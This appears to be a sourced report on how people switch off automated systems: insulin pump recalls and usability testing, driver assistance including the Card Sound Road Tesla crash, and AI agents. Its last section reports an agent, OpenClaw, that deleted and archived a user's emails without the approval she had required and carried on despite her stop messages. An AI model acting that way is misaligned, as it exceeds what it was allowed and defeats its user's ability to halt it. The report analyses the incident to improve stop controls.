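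The participants have to represent the people who will use the device. A pump maker might need separate groups of adolescents, adults with diabetes, caregivers and clinic staff. Each participant works through realistic situations, without help from the moderator, while observers record errors and near misses. The moderator then asks participants what went wrong and why. No fixed number of errors decides the result. The manufacturer has to trace each serious error to its cause and either change the design, instructions or training, or justify the risk that remains. (A later section gives the dates from which the EU AI Act applies to medical devices.)

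These tests commonly include at least 15 people from each user group. If a share p of all users would make a particular error, the probability that at least one of n participants makes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A test with 15 people has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15) of revealing an error that one user in ten makes, but only about a 14% chance of revealing an error that one in a hundred makes. The manufacturer would need 299 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer error at least once. If 100,000 people use the pump, about 1,000 of them would make that error.

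The test also cannot show that serious errors are rare. If none of the 15 participants makes an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test is still good at finding common problems, which the manufacturer can then fix.

The time since training is a more likely explanation for the results from Leipzig than sample size. About 70% of the pump users there did not mention switching to a pen, so a test with 15 people like them would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The FDA recommends a gap between training and testing so that participants can forget some of what they learned, but a gap of hours or days is much shorter than the months or years that may pass before a patient needs the procedure. The pen and the ketone strips are also separate products, often from other companies, so a test of the pump may not cover the whole procedure.

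Testing one version of the instructions does not protect people who read another. In January 2026 Tandem recalled a Czech user guide that instructed users to check that the line was connected to the body, when it should have said "not connected". FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall t:slim X2 insulin pump with interoperable technology* (2026) lists 1,380 units and warns that following the instruction could cause unintended insulin delivery.

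### Notices that ask users to switch something off

When a manufacturer finds a fault in a pump that patients are already using, the first remedy may be to disable a function. In February 2025 Tandem found that a new version of Control-IQ+ could miscalculate the glucose trend after losing contact with the sensor, and so deliver too much or too little insulin. The company asked customers to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately. The recall covered 63 t:slim X2 pumps (FDA, *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology*, 2025) and 85 Tandem Mobi pumps (FDA, *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology*, 2025).

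Tandem put the urgent step first in its instructions, then warned users that the pump would keep delivering insulin at its programmed rates but would no longer adjust them. Airbus had left a comparable warning out of its 2014 emergency procedure. Tandem referred users to the pump's user guide for details. It also telephoned every customer, which is practical for 148 pumps but not for a recall of millions.

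Users find it harder to act on a warning about a function they have never noticed. In 2022 Medtronic asked owners of its MiniMed 600 pumps to turn off Remote Bolus, a feature that lets the user order a dose from a separate device. A nearby attacker might have been able to exploit it while the pump was pairing with other equipment. The feature was on by default, so people who had never used it also had to act, according to HealthITSecurity's *Certain Medtronic Insulin Pumps Pose Healthcare Cybersecurity Risks, FDA Says*.

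Sometimes users need to switch off a function on a different product. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) advised users of CamAPS FX, a dosing algorithm that runs on a phone, to turn off the phone's automatic updates. It warned that an incompatible phone might put the system into manual mode, which users could recognise by a grey or orange screen.

An instruction can also depend on a condition that the user has to recognise. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) explained that the MiniMed 780G pump might fail to check the sensor against a finger-prick reading when the sensor showed more than 400 mg/dL or less than 50 mg/dL. It told users to switch to manual mode if this happened and rely on their meter until they had updated the software. But a person whose glucose really is below 50 mg/dL may be too confused to follow the instruction, so a partner or parent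 needs to know it too. Medtronic had received no complaints about this fault by 5 February 2026.

The update itself could cause a different emergency. If the user was wearing a particular sensor during the installation, the pump might later stop delivering insulin permanently and sound a siren that nobody could silence. Medtronic had received 141 complaints about this. It advised users to consult a health professional about another way to take insulin, which they would have needed to do before the pump stopped. For a later pump, the Flex, the company's first instruction was to stop using the device and "revert to your back-up plan for insulin therapy", according to MiniMed's *Urgent Medical Device Correction*, but patients could follow this only if they already had a plan.

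### Hospital staff and a patient's own pump

Patients in hospital may be too ill to operate a pump they normally manage well, and the staff may not be able to take over. Alaqeel, Almushaigeh and colleagues (2020) surveyed 307 physicians for *Are Physicians in Saudi Arabia Ready for Patients with an Insulin Pump?* and found that 56.7% had poor knowledge of pumps. The sample included 44 specialists in hormone disorders, so the share with poor knowledge was probably higher among other doctors. The survey covers one country and is several years old, but staff interviewed more recently for *It is a false safety net* also named pumps among the gaps in their knowledge. One said it was hard to keep up "when you're not doing just diabetes".

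Nurses at one children's hospital were trained on the hospital's own pumps but not on pumps that patients brought from home. According to *Home Insulin Pump Use in Hospitalized Children With Type 1 Diabetes*, a child could keep a home pump only if a caregiver who knew how to manage it was present, while patients aged 18 or over could manage their own. The hospital also required all pumps to run in manual mode. This arrangement is sensible as long as the caregiver stays or the patient managing the pump does not become confused.

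The most detailed current guidance, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026), instead recommends that adults who can safely manage an automated system keep using it in automated mode. Its panel of 26 specialists cites three randomised trials in which automated delivery increased the time patients spent in the target glucose range by 20 to 30 percentage points. These trials mostly involved people with type 2 diabetes, and the panel warns against applying its advice to children. A hospital may reasonably prefer manual mode because staff then know how much background insulin the pump will deliver, but someone has to adjust the rates as the patient's condition changes, and the nurses at this hospital had not learned how.

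Staff also need to know when a pump has to come off. Olsen and colleagues give these rules, many of which rest on expert opinion:

| Situation | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| Short operation, with no more than one missed meal | Continue the pump |
| Long or complex operation | Change to insulin through a drip |
| MRI scan | Remove the pump and any metal cannula |
| X-ray or CT scan | Follow the manufacturer's instructions; some experts suggest a lead apron over the pump |
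| Ketoacidosis | Stop the pump and treat with other insulin |
| Patient not alert enough to take part in diabetes care | Stop the pump |

Before an operation, the patient should insert a new line away from the surgical site, and a qualified member of staff should check the settings and the amount of insulin left. The anaesthetist must be able to reach the pump during surgery to suspend or disconnect it, and also needs to know which button suspends delivery on that model and that the patient will soon need insulin from another source. The panel therefore wants staff training to include safe removal of the pump and a contingency plan for stopping it unexpectedly. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a UK guideline, says manufacturers offer telephone support around the clock and can typically replace a pump within 24 hours, but a patient cannot go that long without insulin.

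If staff can plan the switch from pump to injections, they inject long-acting insulin two hours before stopping the pump, so that it has taken effect by then. They take the dose from the pump's settings, but some automated systems, such as the Omnipod 5, may show only the day's total insulin, and staff then have to estimate the background share. Olsen and colleagues advise waiting until the injected insulin has largely worn off, about 22 hours after the last long-acting dose, before returning to automated mode. If staff return to it earlier, the algorithm may underestimate how much insulin the patient needs the next day.

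## Driver assistance: what car owners learn and which teaching works

People can buy, rent or borrow a car with driver assistance without any training in how to use it, whereas new users of an insulin pump get training from a clinic or the manufacturer. Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. It usually combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Drivers can interrupt both with everyday movements such as braking, but some of these movements stop only part of the system, and drivers may not know which part is still working.

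### Ways to stop all or part of the system

The table shows the usual arrangement, although details differ between makes.

| Event | Automatic steering | Automatic speed control |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the brake | Usually stops | Stops until the driver resumes it |
| Driver turns the wheel firmly | Stops or pauses | Continues in some cars |
| Driver presses the cancel button | Usually stops | Stops until the driver resumes it |
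| Driver switches the feature off in a menu | Stays off | Stays off |
| System withdraws by itself | Stops | May stop too |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Continues | Driver sets the speed, and cruise control does not brake |

Pressing the accelerator overrides the set speed until the driver releases the pedal, as with ordinary cruise control, but does not switch off any of the automated parts. Adaptive cruise control also stops braking while the pedal is pressed, because braking against the driver's foot could cause a crash. The car still steers itself and feels much as it did before, so a driver who presses the pedal lightly to go a little faster may assume that the car will still brake for whatever is ahead. Some cars also have separate automatic emergency braking, but whether it works while the driver is accelerating depends on the car.

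A system that switches itself off can leave the driver equally unsure. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance systems, Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving Beta. Some described times when the system switched off and they didn't know why. Others said it had switched off for inattention while they were supervising it. The interviewees came from online forums for Tesla enthusiasts, so they probably understood the system better than most owners do.

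These users also switched the system off themselves, often as a precaution. They did so when they expected it to fail, when it steered erratically, when a passenger was uncomfortable, or when its behaviour embarrassed them in front of other drivers. This is good practice for decisions the driver has time to consider, but it prepares drivers poorly for a sudden fault and not at all for the system switching itself off without their noticing. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, has asked carmakers to make deactivation alerts easier to see.

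### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on, limited to 45 miles an hour on this kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

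Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. The pre-trial ruling, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), sets out the facts both sides accepted. McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than a fifth of the way down, and Autopilot stays engaged at that level. The car kept steering and detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning about them or brake.

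The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also turned off automatic emergency braking. Six years after the crash, lawyers and engineers who had the car's data could not agree on which components had been working, so an ordinary driver could hardly have been expected to know at the time.

The car did warn McGee that its cruise control would not brake. This message appears on the dashboard when a driver has overridden the cruise control for six seconds, and McGee's car displayed it 66 seconds before the crash. According to the court order, he received no other alert until 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut down and displayed a message. The car covered about 46 metres in that time. In the analysis of 520 takeovers described earlier, drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to begin to respond. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025),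 by contrast, lists one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds.

McGee's testimony shows that a driver can know he is responsible for driving safely and still be wrong about a particular danger. He said he understood that responsibility and that the car would not stop for stop signs, but he believed that with Autopilot on, it would stop for a parked vehicle. His ideas came from information in the car and probably from online videos, one of which showed Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. According to Tesla, he never read the owner's manual, which was available on the car's touchscreen.

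Tesla's cars also withdraw Autopilot from inattentive drivers, which the court order calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot back on. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. He seems to have learned mainly how to get the system back. The plaintiffs pointed out that Tesla had recorded this behaviour without offering him more training or significantly restricting his use of Autopilot.

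### The verdict and Tesla's defence

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road, and he said he would have avoided the crash if he had been paying attention. He had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. Tesla also argues that its warnings were extensive, and that a better warning in the manual would have made no difference to someone who did not read it. It says no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that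 holding carmakers liable in such cases will discourage them from adding safety features.

The plaintiffs blamed three aspects of the design. Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road even though the manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads. The car monitored the driver's attention by checking whether his hands were on the wheel, not where he was looking. Automatic emergency braking was designed for vehicles in the car's own lane, not for one parked beyond the end of the road. The plaintiffs also argued that the warnings were inadequate. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, thought McGee was confused about what Autopilot could do, but acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that its name or on-screen message confused users.

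Tesla is right that McGee knew he had to watch the road, and better teaching might not have kept him from reaching for the phone. But its point about the manual is also a reason not to rely on manuals. If owners rarely read them, a warning there does little to protect anyone, including people standing at the roadside. A more useful lesson would have addressed McGee's specific mistake by teaching that the car may not brake for an obstacle even while it is steering. The dashboard message came close to this, but a driver looking for a phone on the floor cannot read it.

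Design changes would have depended less on what McGee had learned. Tesla later recalled cars with Autopilot to strengthen the system's controls on drivers' attention. Cummings thought the remedy would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate. It had counted 20 crashes after the recall, and 14 of them involved a frontal collision or a driver who had inadvertently disengaged the system.

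Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the judgment (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

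### How owners learn

McGee was not unusual in learning from videos and from the car itself. In the largest recent survey of how drivers learn, *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) questioned 3,466 people in the United States for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Almost three-quarters of buyers had tried to learn about the adaptive cruise control in their main car, most of them by driving with it or consulting the manual.

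Fewer than one in six buyers said the seller had told them what conditions driver-assistance systems need or when they might not work as expected. Sellers spent slightly more time with new-car buyers than with used-car buyers, and were more likely to praise the technology to them. New-car buyers also believed they understood adaptive cruise control better, but when the researchers tested both groups, they found no difference. Both had a moderate but incomplete understanding. The respondents volunteered through an online platform, so the percentages may not hold for all American drivers.

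Other surveys that Mason and colleagues review suggest that dealership training is often brief. In a 2021 survey of 223 owners who worked for one US company, three-quarters said the dealership had trained them, but only a sixth of those called the training formal. The rest had received an informal overview from a salesperson. In the Netherlands, more than a third of used-car buyers had received no information from the seller about the car's systems, compared with 14% of new-car buyers. Used cars account for about 70% of US car sales, so a programme that reaches only new-car buyers misses most purchases.

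Owning the technology also seems to teach people little about it. Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez, whose surveys Mason and colleagues summarise, found that owners of cars with adaptive cruise control scored 52% on a test of how it works, compared with 47% for people without it. The two groups knew similarly little about its limitations. A driver may use adaptive cruise control every day for a year without encountering a situation where it fails, and each uneventful trip makes failure seem less likely.

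AAA tested learning by experience more directly by following 39 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control through their first six months with it, without instruction. Compared with drivers in an earlier study who had received direct instruction, they had misconceptions about what the system did and where it failed, according to AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn’t Equal Perfect*. Because the two groups came from different studies, something other than instruction may account for part of the difference.

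Some drivers learn from each other. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of people who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving, found that many of them treated online communities as an essential source of information. Several had read about phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for no visible reason, before they experienced it. Such warnings can help drivers recognise a fault sooner, and manuals seldom describe faults so frankly. But the same communities share videos of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

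### Borrowed and rented cars

People who borrow or rent a car usually get even less information. In the survey by Mason and colleagues, most borrowed and rented cars had adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and most of their drivers used these systems. Most had not read about the systems in the manual, and few had talked to anyone about them, although borrowers were about twice as likely as renters to have done so. Unfamiliar cars may be more dangerous in general. In an earlier study that Mason and colleagues cite, nearly two in five drivers in fatal crashes were not the vehicle's registered owner.

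The Lexus in the 2009 crash near San Diego was also on loan, and its engine button had to be pressed for three seconds to turn the engine off. An owner could have learned this from the manual beforehand, but someone who has just been handed the keys has had no chance to read it. An emergency control therefore has to respond to what a frightened driver will naturally do, or have its instructions printed next to it.

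Driver assistance is better in this respect because drivers already brake by habit, and braking is the right way to take over. Someone borrowing a car needs only a brief instruction when they collect it, such as "Brake to take control, and remember that the car may not brake while you are accelerating." Rental companies could print that on a card hanging from the mirror. Mason and colleagues recommend that carmakers provide quick-start guides to each vehicle's features.

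Among respondents, 92% wanted to learn about driver assistance technology when buying a new car and 73% when buying a used one. Fewer were interested when renting or borrowing a car. About a quarter preferred printed material, and a similar number preferred videos.

### Lane systems that drivers switched off

Drivers have easily learned to switch off features that annoy them. Lane departure systems sound a warning, vibrate the seat or wheel, or steer gently when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane. Most act only then, unlike lane centring. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, estimates that these systems could address up to 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles if drivers leave them on.

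Researchers have checked cars that owners brought to dealerships for service to see how many had their lane systems switched on. In an early study of Hondas, only a third had lane departure warning on. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports a larger study, in which 51% of 983 cars from nine manufacturers had their lane system on. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that 87% of nearly 2,400 cars had theirs on.

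Several things changed between the two larger studies, and the researchers could not separate their effects completely.

| | 2017 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Lane system switched on | 51% | 87% |
| Systems that only warn | The most common type | 1% of cars |
| Switched off through a menu | One model | A little over half of cars |
| Front crash prevention switched on | 93% | 96% |

Beeping warnings irritate people more than vibrating ones, and by 2024 most of the carmakers in the study used vibrations or let drivers choose them. The location of the switch also seems to matter. In the 2017 report, switching off the lane system in a Volvo XC90 took several steps in a menu, and 86% of those cars had it on. Most of the other cars had a button. The 2024 study again found that drivers were more likely to leave a system on if its switch was in a menu.

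This is good evidence that systems that are harder to switch off are used more, but weaker evidence that drivers have come to accept them. A researcher who finds a system switched on cannot tell whether the driver likes it, has never noticed it, or has searched the menus and given up. The last two explanations are plausible because surveys show that many owners do not know what their cars can do. In a Dutch survey of more than 1,300 drivers, cited by Mason and colleagues, between 65% and 83% of those whose cars had driver assistance technologies were unaware of them.

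Drivers still switch off what annoys them most. In the 2024 study, 71% of cars with visual speed warnings had them switched on, compared with 14% of cars with audible ones.

### When a hidden switch becomes a problem

An off switch deep in a menu helps keep drivers from disabling a useful feature in a moment of irritation. But if the feature malfunctions at speed, turning it off means looking away from the road, finding the right page and choosing among items with similar names. In the earlier formula, this adds several seconds to the time needed to recall and work the control.

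Drivers can override a single unwanted nudge from a lane system by holding the wheel, but a recurring fault is harder to handle. If a camera repeatedly mistakes a repair line in the road for a lane marking, the driver has to resist each nudge until there is somewhere safe to stop and open the menu. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 faced a far more dangerous version of this problem, in which their override worked each time but the fault returned after five seconds.

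A carmaker can meet both needs with two controls. A quick one, such as a long press on the steering wheel, would suspend the feature for the rest of the trip, and a menu setting would disable it permanently. The dashboard should show when the feature is suspended so that the driver does not rely on it.

IIHS suggests that speed warnings could turn back on each time the driver starts the car. This works well for someone who switched them off in annoyance and forgot. But a driver with a broken sensor needs a setting that lasts, because otherwise they would have to switch the warnings off on every trip until a garage repaired the sensor.

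Teaching can also help here. Mason and colleagues cite evidence that poor understanding may lead people to turn off crash warning and avoidance systems. A driver who knows what a vibration in the seat means may find it less irritating and would have a reason to leave the warning on. IIHS did not ask the owners in its studies what they knew, so its results cannot show whether understanding makes a difference.

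### Knowledge scores and behaviour in an emergency

Researchers can measure the effect of a lesson by asking drivers questions about the system or by watching them drive with it. Asking questions is cheaper, but the two methods often give different results.

Some evidence suggests that understanding the system helps drivers. In a 2021 simulator study cited by Mason and colleagues, drivers with a better understanding of adaptive cruise control reacted faster in several situations where it did not respond. But these drivers may also have been more attentive or more interested in driving, so the study does not show that teaching everyone the same facts would make them react faster.

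In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) tested teaching directly by assigning lessons to participants in two experiments with 60 people each. In the first, everyone learned what each feature was for, how to turn it on and off, and where it was unreliable. One group received only this lesson, another also answered questions and got feedback, and the third had an additional lesson on drivers' own weaknesses, such as distraction and trusting the technology too much.

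In the second experiment, half the participants learned from a video and half in a real car. In each group, some only watched a demonstration and others practised. The video group practised by answering questions during the video, and the car group by driving on a closed course. After training, participants in both experiments answered a questionnaire and then drove in a simulator, where they faced situations that the assistance could not handle.

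| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Rose with all types of training |
| Knowledge, by content | Rose most with feedback |
| Knowledge, by setting | Rose more in a real car than with a video |
| Practice compared with demonstration | Slightly better on video, no different in the car |
| Decisions to deactivate the system | No significant improvement from any type |
| Response time and steering | Better in some comparisons, but inconsistent |

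The most important result for switching off is that the training that raised scores most did not lead to clearly better decisions when the situation arose. Participants had been told how to deactivate the system and when it was unreliable, and their scores showed that they had learned this.

Every participant had some training before the simulator drive, so the experiments compared types of training only with each other. Even the simplest lesson might have been much better than none. The groups were also small, with about 20 people in the first experiment and 15 in the second. If one type of training raised the share of drivers who made the right decision from 50% to 75%, and each driver made only one decision, a comparison between two groups of 20 would miss the improvement more than half the time. The participants met several situations, which made differences easier to detect, but the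 experiments could still have missed a moderate benefit.

### What practice improves

Research on more automated cars may help explain why knowledge and practice have such uneven effects. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared written material, a tutorial and driving practice. Drivers who had practised took control faster than the others but were no better at looking where they needed to. The experimenters concluded that practice mainly speeds up the final movement, not the perception and thinking that should come before it. They did not measure how well the drivers then handled the car.

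A faster movement helps only if it is the right one. In Schnebelen and colleagues' own experiment, 118 people tried switching the automation on and off twice in calm conditions, then drove a simulated Level 3 car while reading a text on a side screen. When a stationary vehicle appeared in their lane, they had eight seconds to avoid it while two faster cars approached in the lane beside them. To change lanes safely, a driver had to find both cars in the mirrors within a few seconds, before the nearer one entered the blind spot. In an earlier study of a similar situation, 59% of participants hit another vehicle.

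The best predictors of avoiding a collision were good spatial memory, good hand-eye coordination and more driving each year. A driver can't acquire any of these from a tutorial. But predictions based on them were right for only about 71% of participants, so other factors, possibly including better training, could also have a substantial effect.

*Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Boelhouwer in which an information manual did not help drivers decide when to take over. However, a review of many takeover experiments, cited by Schnebelen and colleagues, found that drivers with previous takeover training performed better. The two findings are compatible if the useful part of training is practice in taking over.

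Unlike the drivers in these experiments, those using Level 2 assistance should already be watching the road, which gives them a head start. But they may also get no request to take over, because the system can fail without detecting that anything is wrong. They then have to notice the problem themselves, a skill that practice with a predictable alert leaves out. Airline pilots had the same weakness when researchers surprised them with emergencies they had rehearsed in a familiar form. A better exercise for drivers would vary the fault and its timing, and sometimes include no fault.

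### Lessons that drivers will finish

A lesson also has to reach people. Its benefit across all drivers is roughly

B = c × g

where c is the share of drivers who complete the lesson and g is the improvement among those who do. To take invented figures, a lesson that prevents one mistake in ten and reaches 80% of drivers prevents 8% of mistakes overall. A lesson three times as effective that reaches only one driver in six prevents 5%.

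The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety examined the first of these factors in the 2025 training study mentioned at the beginning. In four focus groups, owners of cars with driver assistance said they learned mostly by trial and error, in the car or with family and friends. They rejected the idea of a demonstration by someone such as a dealer. This seems to contradict the survey quoted earlier, in which 52% of drivers said they would like to learn at the dealership. Four focus groups are too few to settle the question, but people may like the idea of a demonstration more than sitting through one.

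The researchers then asked volunteers to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route with its driver assistance on. They told the volunteers that it was a prototype and did not mention that the study was about training. All of them found a flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half received invitations to play short interactive messages at set points along the road. More than 80% of the drivers offered the interactive messages completed most or all of them, and significantly more drivers reported using the messages than the video or the flip-book.

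The messages had the advantage of arriving while the driver was using the feature they described. But the researchers had chosen a quiet route and placed each message on a straight stretch with no merging traffic. A carmaker would have to find such moments automatically on any road, or the messages could distract the driver. The researchers showed that c can be high, but they did not measure whether the messages improved anyone's driving, so their study leaves g unknown.

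### XPeng's compulsory test

The Chinese carmaker XPeng has made the lesson a condition of using the product. According to Auto Express' *China's XPeng enforces special driving test for users of autonomous cars*, owners have to complete a tutorial in the car and pass a test before they can unlock certain driver assistance functions. Brian Gu, a senior XPeng executive, said that the company introduced the requirement when it first launched such functions in China, and that the whole process takes ten minutes. Asked whether Europeans would put up with an exam in their new car, Gu replied that it was "necessary". (A later section covers the legal rules on teaching drivers, including China's.)

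The main weakness of manuals and videos is that people ignore them. The test addresses this because drivers are less likely to pass it without reading the material. Tesla required less of McGee, who only had to enable automatic steering on the touchscreen and accept its limitations before he first used it. A driver can accept a page of warnings without reading it.

Gu gave reasons for the tutorial but no results, such as the share of owners who fail at first or how those who pass behave when the system makes a mistake. The training experiments suggest that ten minutes of instruction with feedback will probably raise drivers' knowledge and may correct beliefs like McGee's about parked cars, but is unlikely to make drivers much better at noticing a sudden failure months later. The test will also miss partners who borrow the car and people who buy it used, unless each new driver has to pass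 it before using the functions.

XPeng is well placed to find out whether its tutorial works. It could give half its new owners the present version and the other half a version in which they also practise switching the system off by braking and steering in an empty car park. A few months later, it could compare how quickly the two groups take over when the system switches off, and how often they press the accelerator while the system is slowing the car. It could also repeat the test without notice to see how much drivers remember.

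## AI assistants and agents: how ordinary users find the off switch

People can start using an AI assistant without passing a test like XPeng's, although some assistants can now delete files, send messages and spend money. In February 2026 Summer Yue gave one of them, OpenClaw, access to her personal email and could not stop it from her phone. Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, which means she works on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software, and it was running on her desktop computer, a Mac mini.

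Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes Yue's posts at length. She had told the agent to check the inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so. It began deleting and archiving emails without showing her a plan. She messaged it to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended all its processes. By then it had removed hundreds of emails from the inbox. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the case as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, dated 23 February 2026.

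### Why the messages did not work

The table sets Yue's account against the steps a user must complete to switch off an automated component.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Yue saw on her phone that the agent was deleting email |
| Identify the component | She knew it was OpenClaw |
| Recall the off switch | She wrote to the agent in her own words and may not have known of a built-in stop command |
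| Work the control | Her messages had no effect, and she had to get to the computer |
| Confirm that it is off | The deletions stopped once she had ended the processes |
| Resume the task | She was left with hundreds of emails to check or restore |

A safeguard had already failed before Yue noticed anything. A language model works from a limited amount of text, called its context window, which holds the user's instructions and everything the agent has read. When the window fills up, the agent compresses the older contents in a step called compaction, which loses some of the detail. Yue said that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction to wait was lost.

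The same instruction had worked for weeks on her test inbox, but that inbox was too small to fill the context window, so her trial didn't include the condition that caused the failure. Her explanation may also be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

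Her stop messages probably failed for a different reason. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*, a Czech report, quotes three of them: "do not do that", "stop, don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters later told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, the program acts on that word without the language model having to interpret it, and the extra words in her messages may have prevented a match.

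The same text box would then take both ordinary requests and a special command, with no visible difference between them. A frightened person tends to add words and capital letters, much as drivers kept pressing Toyota's power button briefly, without effect. OpenClaw's developers could instead make any message containing "stop" halt the agent until the user confirms what they meant. This would sometimes interrupt a harmless request, such as one to stop a newsletter, but the user would lose only a few seconds.

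Afterwards the agent wrote Yue's rule into a memory file, whose contents survive compaction. The rule is now less likely to disappear, but it still works only if the language model follows it. A technical limit would protect her better, because an agent with permission to read email but not to delete it cannot empty an inbox, even if it loses the rule.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". She had not learned from her profession how to stop this particular product. Her case cannot show how often users fail to stop an agent, but it isn't the only one. Root.cz also reports that OpenClaw sent more than 500 messages to a software engineer, Chris Boyd, his wife and random contacts after he connected it to Apple's iMessage. Users cannot take back a message once someone has read it, whereas they can often recover deleted email from a trash folder.

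### What closing the window leaves running

A user may want to turn off an AI feature built into a program, such as one that summarises email. They may also want to stop a task an agent is carrying out, such as clearing an inbox, or end the agent's ongoing access to their accounts so that it cannot start another task. These three actions usually have separate controls, and closing the window may not do any of them.

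Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* explains that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, each have their own virtual computer in the cloud and keep working when the user isn't in ChatGPT. Muse, which Meta introduced in September 2026, also keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to the user only when it needs a decision, according to Kantra's *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (2026).

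A dot can be active when the user has given it no task, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the dot can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content through connected apps, or control a browser or computer. These limits reduce the harm a dot can do unasked, but a user who wants it to stop reading their email has to know that it reads email between conversations.

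Yue's last resort would not work with a dot, because the user cannot end processes on OpenAI's computers. They can use a control in the app, but this requires a working phone and connection. They can also go through the company that holds the account. Dropbox tells its customers to open Settings, choose Apps, click the arrow next to ChatGPT and click Disconnect. Similarly, when the crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 could not switch off a protection, they cut off its data.

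Users have to repeat this for every account, and it may not work everywhere. According to tbreak, Muse can use a browser to reach services that offer no direct connection, logging in with details the user supplies. To block its access to such a service from outside Muse, the user would probably have to change the password and sign out of any open sessions.

### Stop controls and what they leave in place

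OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they can pause a dot at any time. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* explains that the pause control is in the dot's profile. It adds that pausing may not stop tasks users have scheduled separately or jobs the dot has passed to ChatGPT Work or Codex, two other OpenAI products, so users may have to stop these individually.

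According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, users can tap a dot's profile to see what is in progress and what it is watching in the background, and can delete tasks there. A list like this lets a user identify the task causing the trouble, which Knight Capital's staff could not do from their position-monitoring screen.

Help pages and press guides together suggest that a complete stop takes up to five steps.

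1. The user opens the dot's profile and pauses the dot.
2. In the same place, the user looks through the tasks and deletes any that should not continue.
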